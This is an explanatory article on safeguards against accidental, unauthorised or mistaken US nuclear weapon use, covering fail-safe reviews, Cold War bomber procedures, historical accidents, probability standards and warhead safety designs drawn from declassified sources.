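# Nuclear fail-safe reviews and the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use

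## What are nuclear safeguards meant to prevent, and what is a fail-safe review?

Nuclear safeguards are the devices, rules and command arrangements that a nuclear-armed state uses to prevent nuclear explosions its leaders did not intend, or would not have ordered had they known the facts. (The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses the word "safeguards" for its inspections of civil nuclear material, which are a separate subject.) A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a state's nuclear weapons and their command system to find ways the weapons could go off or be used by accident, by mistake or without authority.

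Most of the public evidence on nuclear safeguards and fail-safe reviews comes from the United States, and it is incomplete. In his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Peter Feaver (2017) warned that the subject is highly classified and that how the system really works depends on details that outsiders find hard to assess.

### Three kinds of failure

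Steven Andreasen, who handled defence policy and arms control on the White House's National Security Council staff from 1993 to 2001, defines "failsafe" in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) as the safeguards against "unauthorized, accidental, or mistaken use". These are three different kinds of event, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the others.

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended, caused for example by a crash, a fire or an electrical fault. American B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but William Burr (2010) of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, notes that they spilled radioactive debris on Spanish and Danish territory and that the Air Force nearly lost one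 bomb off the Spanish coast. Nobody can intervene during the seconds of a crash, so the protection has to be built into the weapon. Feaver describes, for example, sensors that block detonation unless the weapon goes through the sequence of spin, gravity and change of altitude expected in intended use.

Those sensors are useless against unauthorised use, which is deliberate use by someone who has no valid order. A missile fired this way flies its normal course, so its sensors register everything they were built to expect. The safeguard against such a launch is a lock whose code somebody else holds, or a rule that no one may be alone with the weapon. In 1990 some independent experts feared unauthorised use in the Navy, which was putting nuclear cruise missiles without coded locks on many of its smaller ships, which would give more sailors access to a weapon they could fire.

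The lock also fails to prevent mistaken use, in which the president gives a valid order based on false information. If sensors wrongly report a missile attack and the president believes the report and orders a reply, the people who hold the codes would be right to release them. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, reports that some analysts argue American warning systems wrongly reported a nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on such a report within the half-hour flight of a missile would have started a global war. Protection against this failure depends on sensors that are checked against one another, people who question what the sensors report, and time to decide.

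Official standards for the weapons make part of the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) has one standard for preventing a nuclear yield from weapons involved in accidents, and another for preventing deliberate arming or launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders". The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent measures against each credible route to an unintended detonation during work on nuclear explosives, and covers unauthorised access under a separate heading. The 1996 wording does not rule out mistaken use, because its exception includes emergency war orders based on a false alarm.

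Some imaginable failures do not fit any of the three categories. In *Fail-Safe*, the 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a fault sends American bombers what looks like a valid order to attack, although no president has been deceived and no officer has rebelled. Such cases are a reason to examine the command system as well as the weapons.

### The always/never dilemma

Safeguards against the misuse of nuclear weapons are hard to design because the weapons must also remain usable. Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who has studied nuclear command for some thirty years, calls this the always/never dilemma. Deterrence requires high assurance that the United States can always carry out a nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack on it. If an adversary believed that a first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong incentive to strike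 early in a crisis. But a single unintended detonation could set off an escalation that threatens civilisation, so there must be equally high assurance that accidental or unauthorised use never happens.

Measures that keep nuclear weapons usable can weaken the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and vice versa. Feaver gives the example of predelegation, in which a president authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy can then no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders, but more people might fire without authority or in the confusion of battle.

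The Navy's dispute over coded locks shows how a safeguard against unauthorised use can also prevent authorised use. By 1990 it was the only American service that had not put permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere, on its nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet 'Fail-Safe Review' to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch*, the Navy held that such restrictions were unnecessary and would reduce the deterrent effect of its weapons. With PALs, a ship's captain would need the code as well as the order. If an attack cut the link to whoever held the code, he might have a valid order but be unable to arm the weapon. In Feaver's words, the system would "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". But Barry Blechman of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told the newspaper that there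 was "absolutely no excuse" for leaving the locks off.

The argument has no general answer because it depends on how likely the link is to break, how likely a crew is to act alone, and how much an adversary would exploit either. Feaver agrees that there is no single best balance, and says that it shifts with technology and the international situation. He also describes what he calls the paradox of control. The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason those subordinates have to find work-arounds to do their jobs, and the commanders may not know about the work-arounds or understand them. A stronger lock can therefore make authorised use less reliable (the "always" side) and give less protection than expected against accidental or unauthorised use (the "never" side).

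### From the sensor to the crew

Where a safeguard belongs depends on the path an order takes. In the American system, nuclear command and control (the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which the country decides on nuclear use and orders it) begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it leaves the ground. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that warning teams then give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that an attack is under way, and that ground radars can add evidence roughly ten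 minutes after launch, depending on where the missile came from. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the system compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that whatever causes a false reading on an infrared sensor will not necessarily cause one on a radar.

If the warning appears credible, officers open an emergency conference and bring in more and more senior people until they reach the president. Some people with experience of the process described a notification as informal as a call to the president's mobile phone, while General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, described a formal procedure to Knight-Boyle. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon centre convenes a separate decision conference. The president may choose from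 prepared options in a briefcase carried by a military aide, ask for a new one, or do nothing. Advisers may object, but he does not need anyone's agreement. He proves his identity with a code from a card he carries, and the command centre turns his decision into an emergency action message, a coded and authenticated order to the forces. Crews in missile control centres, submarines and bombers check that the message is authentic and then carry out the order.

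Authentication confirms that an order to use nuclear weapons came from the president, but not that the warning that prompted it was true. If the president acts on a false warning, every later step can still work as designed. Unauthorised use bypasses the president and begins near the bottom of the chain of command. An accident, such as a fire on a bomber carrying nuclear weapons, could cause a detonation without any order.

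A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that a president who wanted to launch before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Knight-Boyle points out that the president might decide before the ground radars had reported. This time limit applies only to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack and before its warheads arrive. A president can also wait, since bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might well survive the attack.

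### Why silence meant "turn back"

The phrase "fail safe" is older than nuclear weapons. *Fail Safe*, a Time magazine article from the late 1950s, traced it to an engineering rule that designers should assume any device that can fail will fail, and design it so that the failure does little or no harm. Its example was the dead man's throttle on American railways, which stops the train if the driver dies and his grip relaxes.

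The Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that flew the long-range bombers, borrowed the idea when its warning time began to shrink. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first test of an intercontinental missile. The command began cutting the time it needed to launch its alert bombers from two hours to 15 minutes. A force that reacts so quickly may have to take off before anyone knows whether the attack is real and before the president has decided what to do.

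The answer was a procedure that the Air Force called "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a history commissioned by the Department of Defense, set out how it worked. Bombers took off on warning and flew to a designated point outside enemy territory. There they turned round and went home automatically, unless they had received a coded "go" order to continue. (The National Security Archive describes the bombers as circling at such points until an order came either way; the official history and the Air Force's own memorandum of 1958 both have them turning back without one.)

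Because radio contact was unreliable, the Air Force had its bombers turn back unless they received an order to attack. In October 1957 the head of the Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, wrote that redirecting the bombers by high-frequency radio after launch would be "next to impossible". Wainstein and colleagues remark that he may have exaggerated, since he wanted money for a better radio system. But if bombers had been told to continue unless recalled, any crew that was badly briefed or missed the recall because of a radio fault would have flown on towards the Soviet Union. A false alarm and a radio fault together would have been enough to start a war.

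In trials between 15 November 1957 and 15 January 1958, the command flew 65 test missions in which crews tried to pick up the "go" code before they reached their turning point. Fifty succeeded, or about 77 per cent, and the main causes of failure were poor briefing and deficiencies in the supporting ground facilities. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in 1958 for the heads of the armed services, reports that 95 per cent of the aircraft tested had received the message. The two figures may not cover the same flights, and the first counts missions while the second counts aircraft. On either count, some crews missed the message. Because the default was to return, each missed message in a war would have reduced the United States' retaliation, a loss on the "always" side that the Air Force accepted.

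In the same memorandum, the Chief of Staff anticipated that future warning radars would pick up false targets. He wrote that the Air Force would not want to launch missiles in that situation, because nobody could recall them. Bombers could be recalled, and on 1 March 1958 he instructed the Strategic Air Command to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency. He claimed that this could be done "without the slightest risk" if the alarm turned out to be false.

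That claim was too strong, because Soviet radar operators could see bombers coming but could not see the instruction that would turn them round. The procedure also relied on the crews. Time reported that they had permission to arm their weapons only beyond the fail-safe point, but Burr cites the memoir of a B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who recalled that no electronic interlock on the aircraft prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. The procedure therefore protected well against a false alarm but poorly against a crew that chose to go on. It could not prevent crashes either, and the bombers lost in Spain and Greenland belonged to a programme that kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock.

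### What makes a review a fail-safe review

In 1990 Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a "fail-safe review" of American and Soviet safeguards. He took the name from the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe* rather than from the bomber procedure of the same name. His campaign led to the Kirkpatrick committee, which reported in 1992. In its defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new review, to be conducted "in a manner similar to" the committee's.

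The United States already checks its nuclear weapons extensively. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) makes four standards of surety (the official term for safety, security and control together) permanent policy. The armed services certify each weapon system against design criteria, and inspectors check whether units follow the rules. This work is continuous and generally covers one weapon or one unit at a time. Most of the people who do it belong to the organisations that own the weapons.

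A fail-safe review is independent, occasional and much wider in scope. Nunn wanted it done by experts who were not then responsible for the safety of nuclear weapons. The 2022 act covers the weapons, the command and communications systems and the warning sensors together, so that reviewers can examine how they interact. In *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that lobbied for the act, calls such reviews "periodic". That is more a hope than a description, since the review Congress ordered ended in 2024, 32 years after the Kirkpatrick report.

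Feaver's summary of past reviews of nuclear command is probably the best argument for the wide scope. Some reviews found faulty hardware, such as gaps in communications. More often they found that people had interpreted rules in ways nobody intended, or that officials had quietly worked around a cumbersome procedure. A technical study of a safety device will show whether it works, but is unlikely to reveal that the people who are supposed to use it have found a way to avoid it.

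The proper scope of a fail-safe review is disputed. Andreasen counts policy changes as failsafe measures, including a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and limits on the president's sole authority. The act uses the narrower phrase "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear systems. On the narrow reading, reviewers could find every sensor, lock and procedure in good order without considering that a president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

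## How small must the chance of an accidental detonation be?

An accident to an early American nuclear bomb in storage could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear core was not inside it. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991), a report to Congress from the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes how between 1945 and 1951 a crew member inserted the core, a capsule of fissile material, by hand on the way to the target and removed it before landing if the mission was called off.

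William Stevens (2001) recalled in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (S2C means safety, security and control) that crews also left the batteries out of early weapons until they were preparing a strike, because the batteries needed charging and lasted less than a month once installed. Stevens spent three decades on weapon safety, mostly at Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons.

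Both protections disappeared in the mid-1950s. Sandia adopted thermal batteries, which can sit in a weapon for years because they are inert until an electrical pulse starts a reaction inside them. By 1957 designers had also replaced the removable capsule with the sealed pit, a core permanently enclosed in the high explosive. Engineers called these weapons "wooden bombs" because they needed hardly more care than a piece of wood. But a wooden bomb always contained everything a nuclear explosion requires, and much of its safety depended on electrically driven switches. In 1954 an engineer named Delfred Olson had technical trouble with one of these switches. Sandia's vice president for development told him that the schedule could not slip, which Stevens took to mean that management would trade some safety for time. Olson's team fixed the fault before the deadline.

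Meanwhile, the armed forces were moving these weapons out of storage. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) lists bombs on airborne alert, bombs on ground alert, missiles ready to fire and air defence weapons, some of them deployed with allied forces. Sandia's engineers concluded that weapons were far more exposed to situations where an accident or a deliberate act could set one off.

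### A limit borrowed from floods and earthquakes

In 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development tried to work out how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. The Federation of American Scientists says the study appears to be unavailable, but its results survive in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a paper by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the military's joint organisation for nuclear weapons.

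The Army analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and converted each into the nuclear yield that would have done comparable harm to people and property. They then plotted how often catastrophes of each size had happened. They reasoned that since the nation had survived these, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. They proposed roughly that rate as the limit for wartime and about a tenth of it for peacetime. The peacetime limits were as follows (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons):

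| Yield of the weapon | Tolerable accidental explosions per year | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 0.00001 | over 99% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 0.00005 | over 99% |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 0.0003 | over 99% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 0.002 | 98% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 0.008 | 92% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 0.05 | 61% |

Together, these limits allow about 0.06 explosions a year, or one every 17 years, and more than four in five would be below a kiloton.

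Martin Hellman of Stanford University doubted the quality of the 1957 report in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The report came from a military command at Sandia Base, not from the laboratory. Hellman assumed that the Army had matched expected deaths from accidental explosions to deaths from natural disasters, which he put at about 500 a year. On that assumption, the limit for the largest bombs implies 50 million deaths per explosion, which he called ridiculous. His calculation omits the tenfold margin between the disaster rate and the peacetime limit. Including it reduces the implied toll to 5 million, which is very high but not absurd for a bomb of more than 10 megatons on a large city.

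A better objection to the yardstick, most of which is already in the 1957 paper, is that a comparison based on deaths and damage leaves out the worst possible result of an accidental detonation, a nuclear war, which no flood could start. An enemy might see an opportunity in the confusion and attack, or American commanders might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. People would also blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident, whereas they treat floods as tragic but unavoidable.

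The 1957 paper turned the Army's yearly limits into limits that weapon designers could use. It multiplied each one by an assumed weapon life of ten years and divided by the number of weapons of that yield. Those numbers are still secret, but if there had been 1,000 bombs of over 10 megatons, each would have been permitted a one in 10 million chance of accidental detonation over its life. The paper recommended that figure as the design goal for all weapons and all causes together. It allotted only a tenth of this to component failure because it assumed that human error would cause ten times as many accidents, a ratio it acknowledged was based on limited knowledge and "educated guesses".

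The goal allowed an exception if meeting it would make a weapon militarily unusable. The limit for a ready weapon above 10 kilotons, including a bomb already loaded on an aircraft, could then rise to one in 50,000. This was 200 times the risk normally allowed, and the justification was that a country that wants to be able to retaliate must accept some danger. The author assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready at any time. The looser limit permits an expected 0.02 detonations over the weapons' lives if 1,000 of 10,000 weapons are ready, and 0.2, or roughly a one in five chance of a detonation, if all 10,000 are. He warned that new operational concepts could significantly increase the number of ready weapons, and the alert postures that Sandia described in 1961 were such a change.

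The paper was written for discussion and was not approved policy. The requirements then in circulation also varied. For weapons in storage, those drafted in 1956 and early 1957 ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), Fred Iklé and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stressed that a tiny risk accumulates. If the chance of a detonation were one in a million on each flight, for example, the chance of at least one in 100,000 flights would be almost one in ten. They took little comfort from the absence of any such explosion so far, since that record came from a smaller force on a lower state of alert. They also gave much more weight than the Army had to deliberate acts by people with access to the weapons, a danger that comparisons with earthquakes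 could not measure.

### The accident record

The official list of American nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries. Researchers from the Departments of Defense and Energy compiled it in December 1980 and January 1981 from the available records, using the definitions of the time. The total therefore depends on how complete those records were and how an accident was defined. In his own summary of the accidents, Kidder found that 84 per cent involved aircraft.

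None of the accidents produced a nuclear explosion. This is weak evidence of good design for the early accidents, since a bomb without its capsule could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The accidents of the 1960s were harder tests because they involved sealed weapons.

The closest call on record came on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the reports that Sandia's investigators wrote the following month. As the aircraft broke up, the forces on the first bomb pulled out the lanyards connecting it to the plane, much as a deliberate release would have done. Its parachute opened, and then its thermal battery and several other devices operated. The bomb went through its normal arming sequence on the way down, except that the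 arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". It landed essentially intact. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier.

Sensors that distinguish an attack from an accident by how a bomb falls were little help here, because the first bomb fell as its designers intended for an attack.

Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety work at Sandia, reviewed the case in 1969. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe", and that the Mark 39 had not been safe enough for airborne alert. He worried that a short circuit in a disintegrating aircraft could have sent the switch the signal to arm. According to Stevens, switches of this type had a small electric motor and moved when 28 volts reached it. Stevens also recorded that Sandia's designers had disagreed in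 1955 over whether a weapon should have a second, high-voltage safety switch. Lee Hollingsworth, who led the group responsible for the Mark 39, thought the low-voltage switch was enough.

The case against Jones's alarm is that the switch worked as intended, not by luck. It was there to stop the bomb from arming without the crew's consent, and the crew had not consented. Both sides agree on what happened to the bomb but disagree about how likely the break-up was to put 28 volts on the right wire. One crash cannot settle that, and neither can counting how many of the bomb's devices "failed", because several of them were barriers only while the bomb was in the aircraft. Still, Jones seems to have the better argument on the point that matters for design: after a crash had imitated a release, the bomb had no second, independent barrier that anyone could identify.

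The crashes in Spain and Greenland instead tested whether the high explosive around a bomb's sealed core could detonate without causing a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and the high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. The Air Force then cut back its airborne alert. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the ice near Thule, Greenland. The high explosive in its four bombs detonated, destroying the bombs and spreading plutonium. The clean-up took four months, and the Air Force ended airborne alert altogether. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

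### One in a billion, one in a million

The limits that American designers still cite were set in the weeks after Thule, following discussions that began in 1967. Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which connected the Department of Defense with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for building the weapons. According to Stevens, Walske was troubled that a typical requirement of the time limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 gave a national risk of one in 100, which no politician could have accepted. Sandia's engineers had been working to one in a million per accident.

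Walske therefore separated accidents from everyday conditions. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reprints his text. It sets these limits:

- In normal environments, before launch or the signal that begins arming, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion (1 in 10⁹) per weapon lifetime.
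- In abnormal environments, before the same point, it must not exceed one in a million (1 in 10⁶) per exposure or accident.
- If the high explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage and operation, which the weapon must survive and remain reliable. It does not have to remain reliable in abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, so designers can meet the limit for these environments with parts that an accident ruins. For the period between a warhead's launch and its final arming signal, Walske set a looser minimum standard of one in 10,000.

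For a stockpile of 30,000 weapons, the first limit gives 30,000 × 10⁻⁹, or an expected 0.00003 detonations over the stockpile's lifetime, about one chance in 33,000. The old figure of one in a million, read as a limit per weapon, would have given 0.03, or three chances in 100. Thirty-two accidents, each involving one weapon that just met the accident limit, would add a similar amount to the new total, an expected 0.000032 detonations.

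These totals cover only part of the risk, because Walske's first two limits apply only to component malfunctions in a weapon that has received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. They do not cover a technician who connects the wrong cable or an officer who arms a bomb without orders. The 1957 paper put the risk from human error at ten times the risk from component failure. If that guess was anywhere near right, a stockpile could meet Walske's limits while most of its risk came from sources outside their scope.

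The third limit defines one-point safety. A typical implosion weapon produces its full yield only if the explosive around the core goes off at several points almost simultaneously and squeezes the core evenly. If a blow sets off the explosive at one point, the explosion should squeeze the core unevenly and blow it apart. Walske required one-point safety to come from the nuclear design itself, without relying on a mechanical device that blocks the reaction.

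Kidder thought that this last condition should be reconsidered. A mechanical block can prevent a nuclear yield even if the explosive goes off at many points, so a warhead with a block might be safer than one that is inherently one-point safe and has none. Accidents can strike at more than one point. The Drell panel worried that if a Trident missile's third-stage motor exploded during loading, fragments could hit the surrounding warheads in several places. For years American laboratories also studied what they called the "popcorn" problem, in which one weapon going off might set off others beside it.

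### Why tests cannot carry the claim

If a weapon has a probability p of detonating in a certain kind of accident, and engineers stage n such accidents, the chance that none causes a detonation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a detonation, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 3/n.

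To support one in a million this way would take about three million crashes or fires without a detonation, and to support one in a billion per lifetime would take three billion weapon lifetimes. The historical record is no substitute, because 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are consistent with a true rate as high as 9 per cent per accident, which is 90,000 times Walske's limit. It is also unclear what the three million tests should be, since a real crash can combine impact, crushing and fire in any order. Sandia's engineers thought the chance of an accident-induced failure was relatively small, but wrote in 1961 that it could "never be assumed to be negligible" because they lacked complete information on such conditions.

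Engineers can make the one-in-a-million claim practical to test by dividing it between two safety switches. The Drell panel explained that tests and analysis can give confidence that a single well-designed switch will fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing the one-in-a-million claim directly would take three million. If two such switches fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million.

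Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the switches fail independently, which separate tests of each switch cannot establish. Suppose that in one out of every 100 cases where the first switch fails, the same cause, such as a fire, also disables the second. The combined risk is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit, although each switch still passes its own tests. To guard against this kind of common-cause failure, engineers have to give a physical explanation of why no credible accident could defeat both switches, for instance because the two respond to quite different things, and then test each step of the explanation. They use fault trees, diagrams that trace every known combination of failures leading to a detonation.

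A fault tree contains only the paths that somebody has thought of. In 1952 or 1953 Stevens watched soldiers train on a practice warhead that instructors had wired with faults. A technician saw an abnormal reading and pulled out the arming plug, a safety feature whose removal was the recognised way to make the weapon safe. Pulling it out fired the detonators. With a real warhead, hundreds of pounds of high explosive would have killed everyone in the building.

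The case for a weapon's safety rests partly on calculations, which can also be wrong. By 1990 faster computers allowed the weapons laboratories to model explosions in three dimensions, and this showed that the earlier two-dimensional results were inadequate and sometimes misleading. The Drell panel, in a passage that Kidder reprinted, reported that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than previously believed.

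The panel did not consider "one in a million" a special threshold and cared more about whether designers could be confident of having achieved it. In any dispute, it wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who held that a weapon was safe, since a lack of evidence of danger was not enough. It also asked for "red teams" from outside the group developing the weapon to look for dangers that the designers had overlooked. A claim that a weapon is safe enough therefore has to rest on a structured argument consisting of a list of the accidents considered, physical reasons why separate barriers would survive them or fail safely, test results for each barrier, and a record of serious attempts by outsiders to prove the claim wrong.

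## How is a warhead designed to stay safe in an accident?

In 1968 Carl Walske gave weapon designers a limit of one nuclear detonation in a million accidents, but did not tell them how to meet it. By 1972 engineers at Sandia had devised a system of electrical barriers to do so, which they called enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS). It entered the stockpile in 1977 with a version of the Air Force's B61 bomb. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, traces Sandia's approach to lessons from accidents, incidents and tests.

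### Keeping stray electricity out

A warhead detonates as intended when electrical energy fires the detonators in its high explosive. Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) puts the parts that fire the detonators inside an exclusion region, where cases and barriers block every unintended source of energy. Power for arming and firing can enter only through small openings covered by switches called strong links. Each weapon has two strong links, and both must close before it can arm. The House Armed Services Committee's panel under Sidney Drell explained in 1990 that one closes on a coded input from the operator and the other on motion, such as the spin or trajectory of the weapon's intended flight.

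Engineers call the coded input the unique signal. Older switches, such as the one that kept the Goldsboro bomb from arming, responded to a steady voltage, which many wires in an aircraft carry. A strong link responds only to a distinctive pattern. If the pattern had 20 pulses, each either long or short, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns, and a random string of 20 pulses would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. A fault could keep sending pulses, so this figure holds only if one wrong pulse locks the switch. The pattern should also be irregular, because a loose wire might repeat the same pulse many times.

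The unique signal's pattern need not be secret, because it only has to be unlike anything that a crash or fire produces. A PAL code has to stop a person who is trying to get past the lock.

The aircraft has to be able to send the signal, and in 1988 many could not. According to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the annual report to the president by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, the two departments had agreed to put a signal generator in the cockpit of every nuclear-capable tactical aircraft by 2000. Until then, they relied on restrictive procedures. On that timetable, a bomb that entered service in 1980 might go 20 years without an aircraft that could make full use of its safety switches.

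Switches that respond to motion are called environmental sensing devices, and they guard mainly against human error on the ground. If a missile warhead cannot arm until its switch has detected the motion of a launch, a technician cannot arm it by connecting the wrong cable. Sandia's staff described the devices to the military as "goofproofers". The National Security Archive, summarising the history by Stevens, reports that Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

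A motion sensor gives less protection when an accident moves the bomb much as an attack would, as at Goldsboro. Unless the sensor can distinguish such a fall from a real release, a modern bomb would depend on the strong link that needs the unique signal. The chance of failure would then be closer to one in 1,000, the figure for a single switch, than to one in a million, the figure for two. Whether current sensors can make this distinction is not public.

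### Why the parts must fail in the right order

A fire hot enough to destroy one strong link may well destroy the other. Designers guard against this common-cause failure by adding a weak link, a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor, which stores electrical charge. They build it to fail permanently at a lower temperature, or under less crushing, than the strong links can withstand.

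Consider a bomber that catches fire on the runway with a bomb aboard:

1. Burning fuel strips the insulation from the aircraft's wiring, and current reaches wires that lead into the bomb. Nobody has sent the unique signal and the bomb has not flown, so both strong links are open and the current stops at the barrier.
2. Heat spreads inward until the capacitor reaches its failure temperature and stops working for good. The bomb can no longer fire its detonators, even if power gets inside.
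3. The fire continues, and the strong links or the barrier fail. Stray current can now enter the exclusion region, but no working part remains that could deliver it to the detonators.

If the strong links failed before the capacitor, the barrier would be gone while the firing parts still worked. Stray current could then fire the detonators almost simultaneously, which one-point safety does not protect against. Kidder wrote that near-simultaneous detonations at or near the detonators would "surely" produce a large nuclear yield in a weapon without a mechanical block.

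Designers place strong and weak links close together so that they are exposed to the same conditions. Otherwise, a strong link could fail before a weak link even if it is built to survive higher temperatures. Suppose the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 250°C, and the strong links fail at 600°C (both figures are invented). If the strong links faced the flames and the capacitor was on the far side of the bomb, the strong links might reach 600°C while the capacitor was still at 200°C.

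The weak link's failure also has to be irreversible. A damaged weapon is already dangerous to the people who recover it, and a weak link that started working again as it cooled would add to the danger. On 5 December 1964, someone checking the electronics of a Minuteman missile in South Dakota repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse, which set off a small rocket. The blast knocked the missile's 1.2-megaton warhead loose, and it fell about 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. A Sandia report published by the National Security Archive describes how engineers, alarmed that static electricity might trigger a detonation during the recovery, insisted on isolating the warhead electrically from the crane.

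Weak links protect a warhead only if an accident heats or crushes them enough to break them. The first Goldsboro bomb landed essentially intact, so a weak link might have survived, leaving only the strong links to prevent a detonation.

### Explosives that resist fire and impact

ENDS blocks only the electrical route to a detonation. A fire or an impact can also set off the high explosive directly. Even without a nuclear yield, that scatters plutonium, as it did at Palomares and Thule. Insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, is much harder to set off. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from the panel's report, compared the two kinds:

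| Measure | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that starts a detonation | about 0.001 ounces | more than 4 ounces |
| Diameter below which a detonation dies out | about 0.1 inches | 0.5 inches |
| Shock pressure needed to detonate it | about 20 kilobars | about 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed needed to detonate it | about 100 mph | about 1,200 to 1,300 mph |

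The two Palomares bombs whose explosive went off hit the ground at an estimated 150 and 220 mph, fast enough to detonate conventional explosive but far too slow to detonate insensitive explosive.

Insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a warhead needs a heavier and bulkier charge. This matters little in a large bomb, but it is a severe problem in an artillery shell that has to fit a barrel 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide.

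Even if the explosive does not detonate, a fire can melt and spread the plutonium. A fire-resistant pit encloses the plutonium in a metal shell that should contain it for several hours in burning aircraft fuel, at about 1,000°C. But a crash can puncture the shell, and Kidder pointed out that burning missile propellant can reach about 2,000°C and melt the shell. The shell is also useless if the surrounding explosive detonates. It therefore improves safety most in a bomb or cruise missile that already has insensitive explosive.

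Preventing an explosion does more to limit contamination than containing the plutonium in a fire. Drell and colleagues estimated that if one warhead's explosive detonated, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind and cost half a billion dollars or more to clean up. A fire without a detonation would contaminate about one square kilometre. An explosion turns much more of the plutonium into particles small enough to lodge in the lungs.

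### Why weapons with known faults stayed in service

Sandia had worked out ENDS by 1972, but in 1990 only 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had it, and only 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. Stevens describes how Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter in 1974 arguing that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems serious enough to require retirement or modification. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions".

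Sandia's staff then began giving officials what they called the "burned-board briefing", in which they displayed a board of weapon parts that had been burned and crushed. Stevens recalled that some officials, including Donald Cotter, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, became so angry that their comments "defied reason". These officials took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

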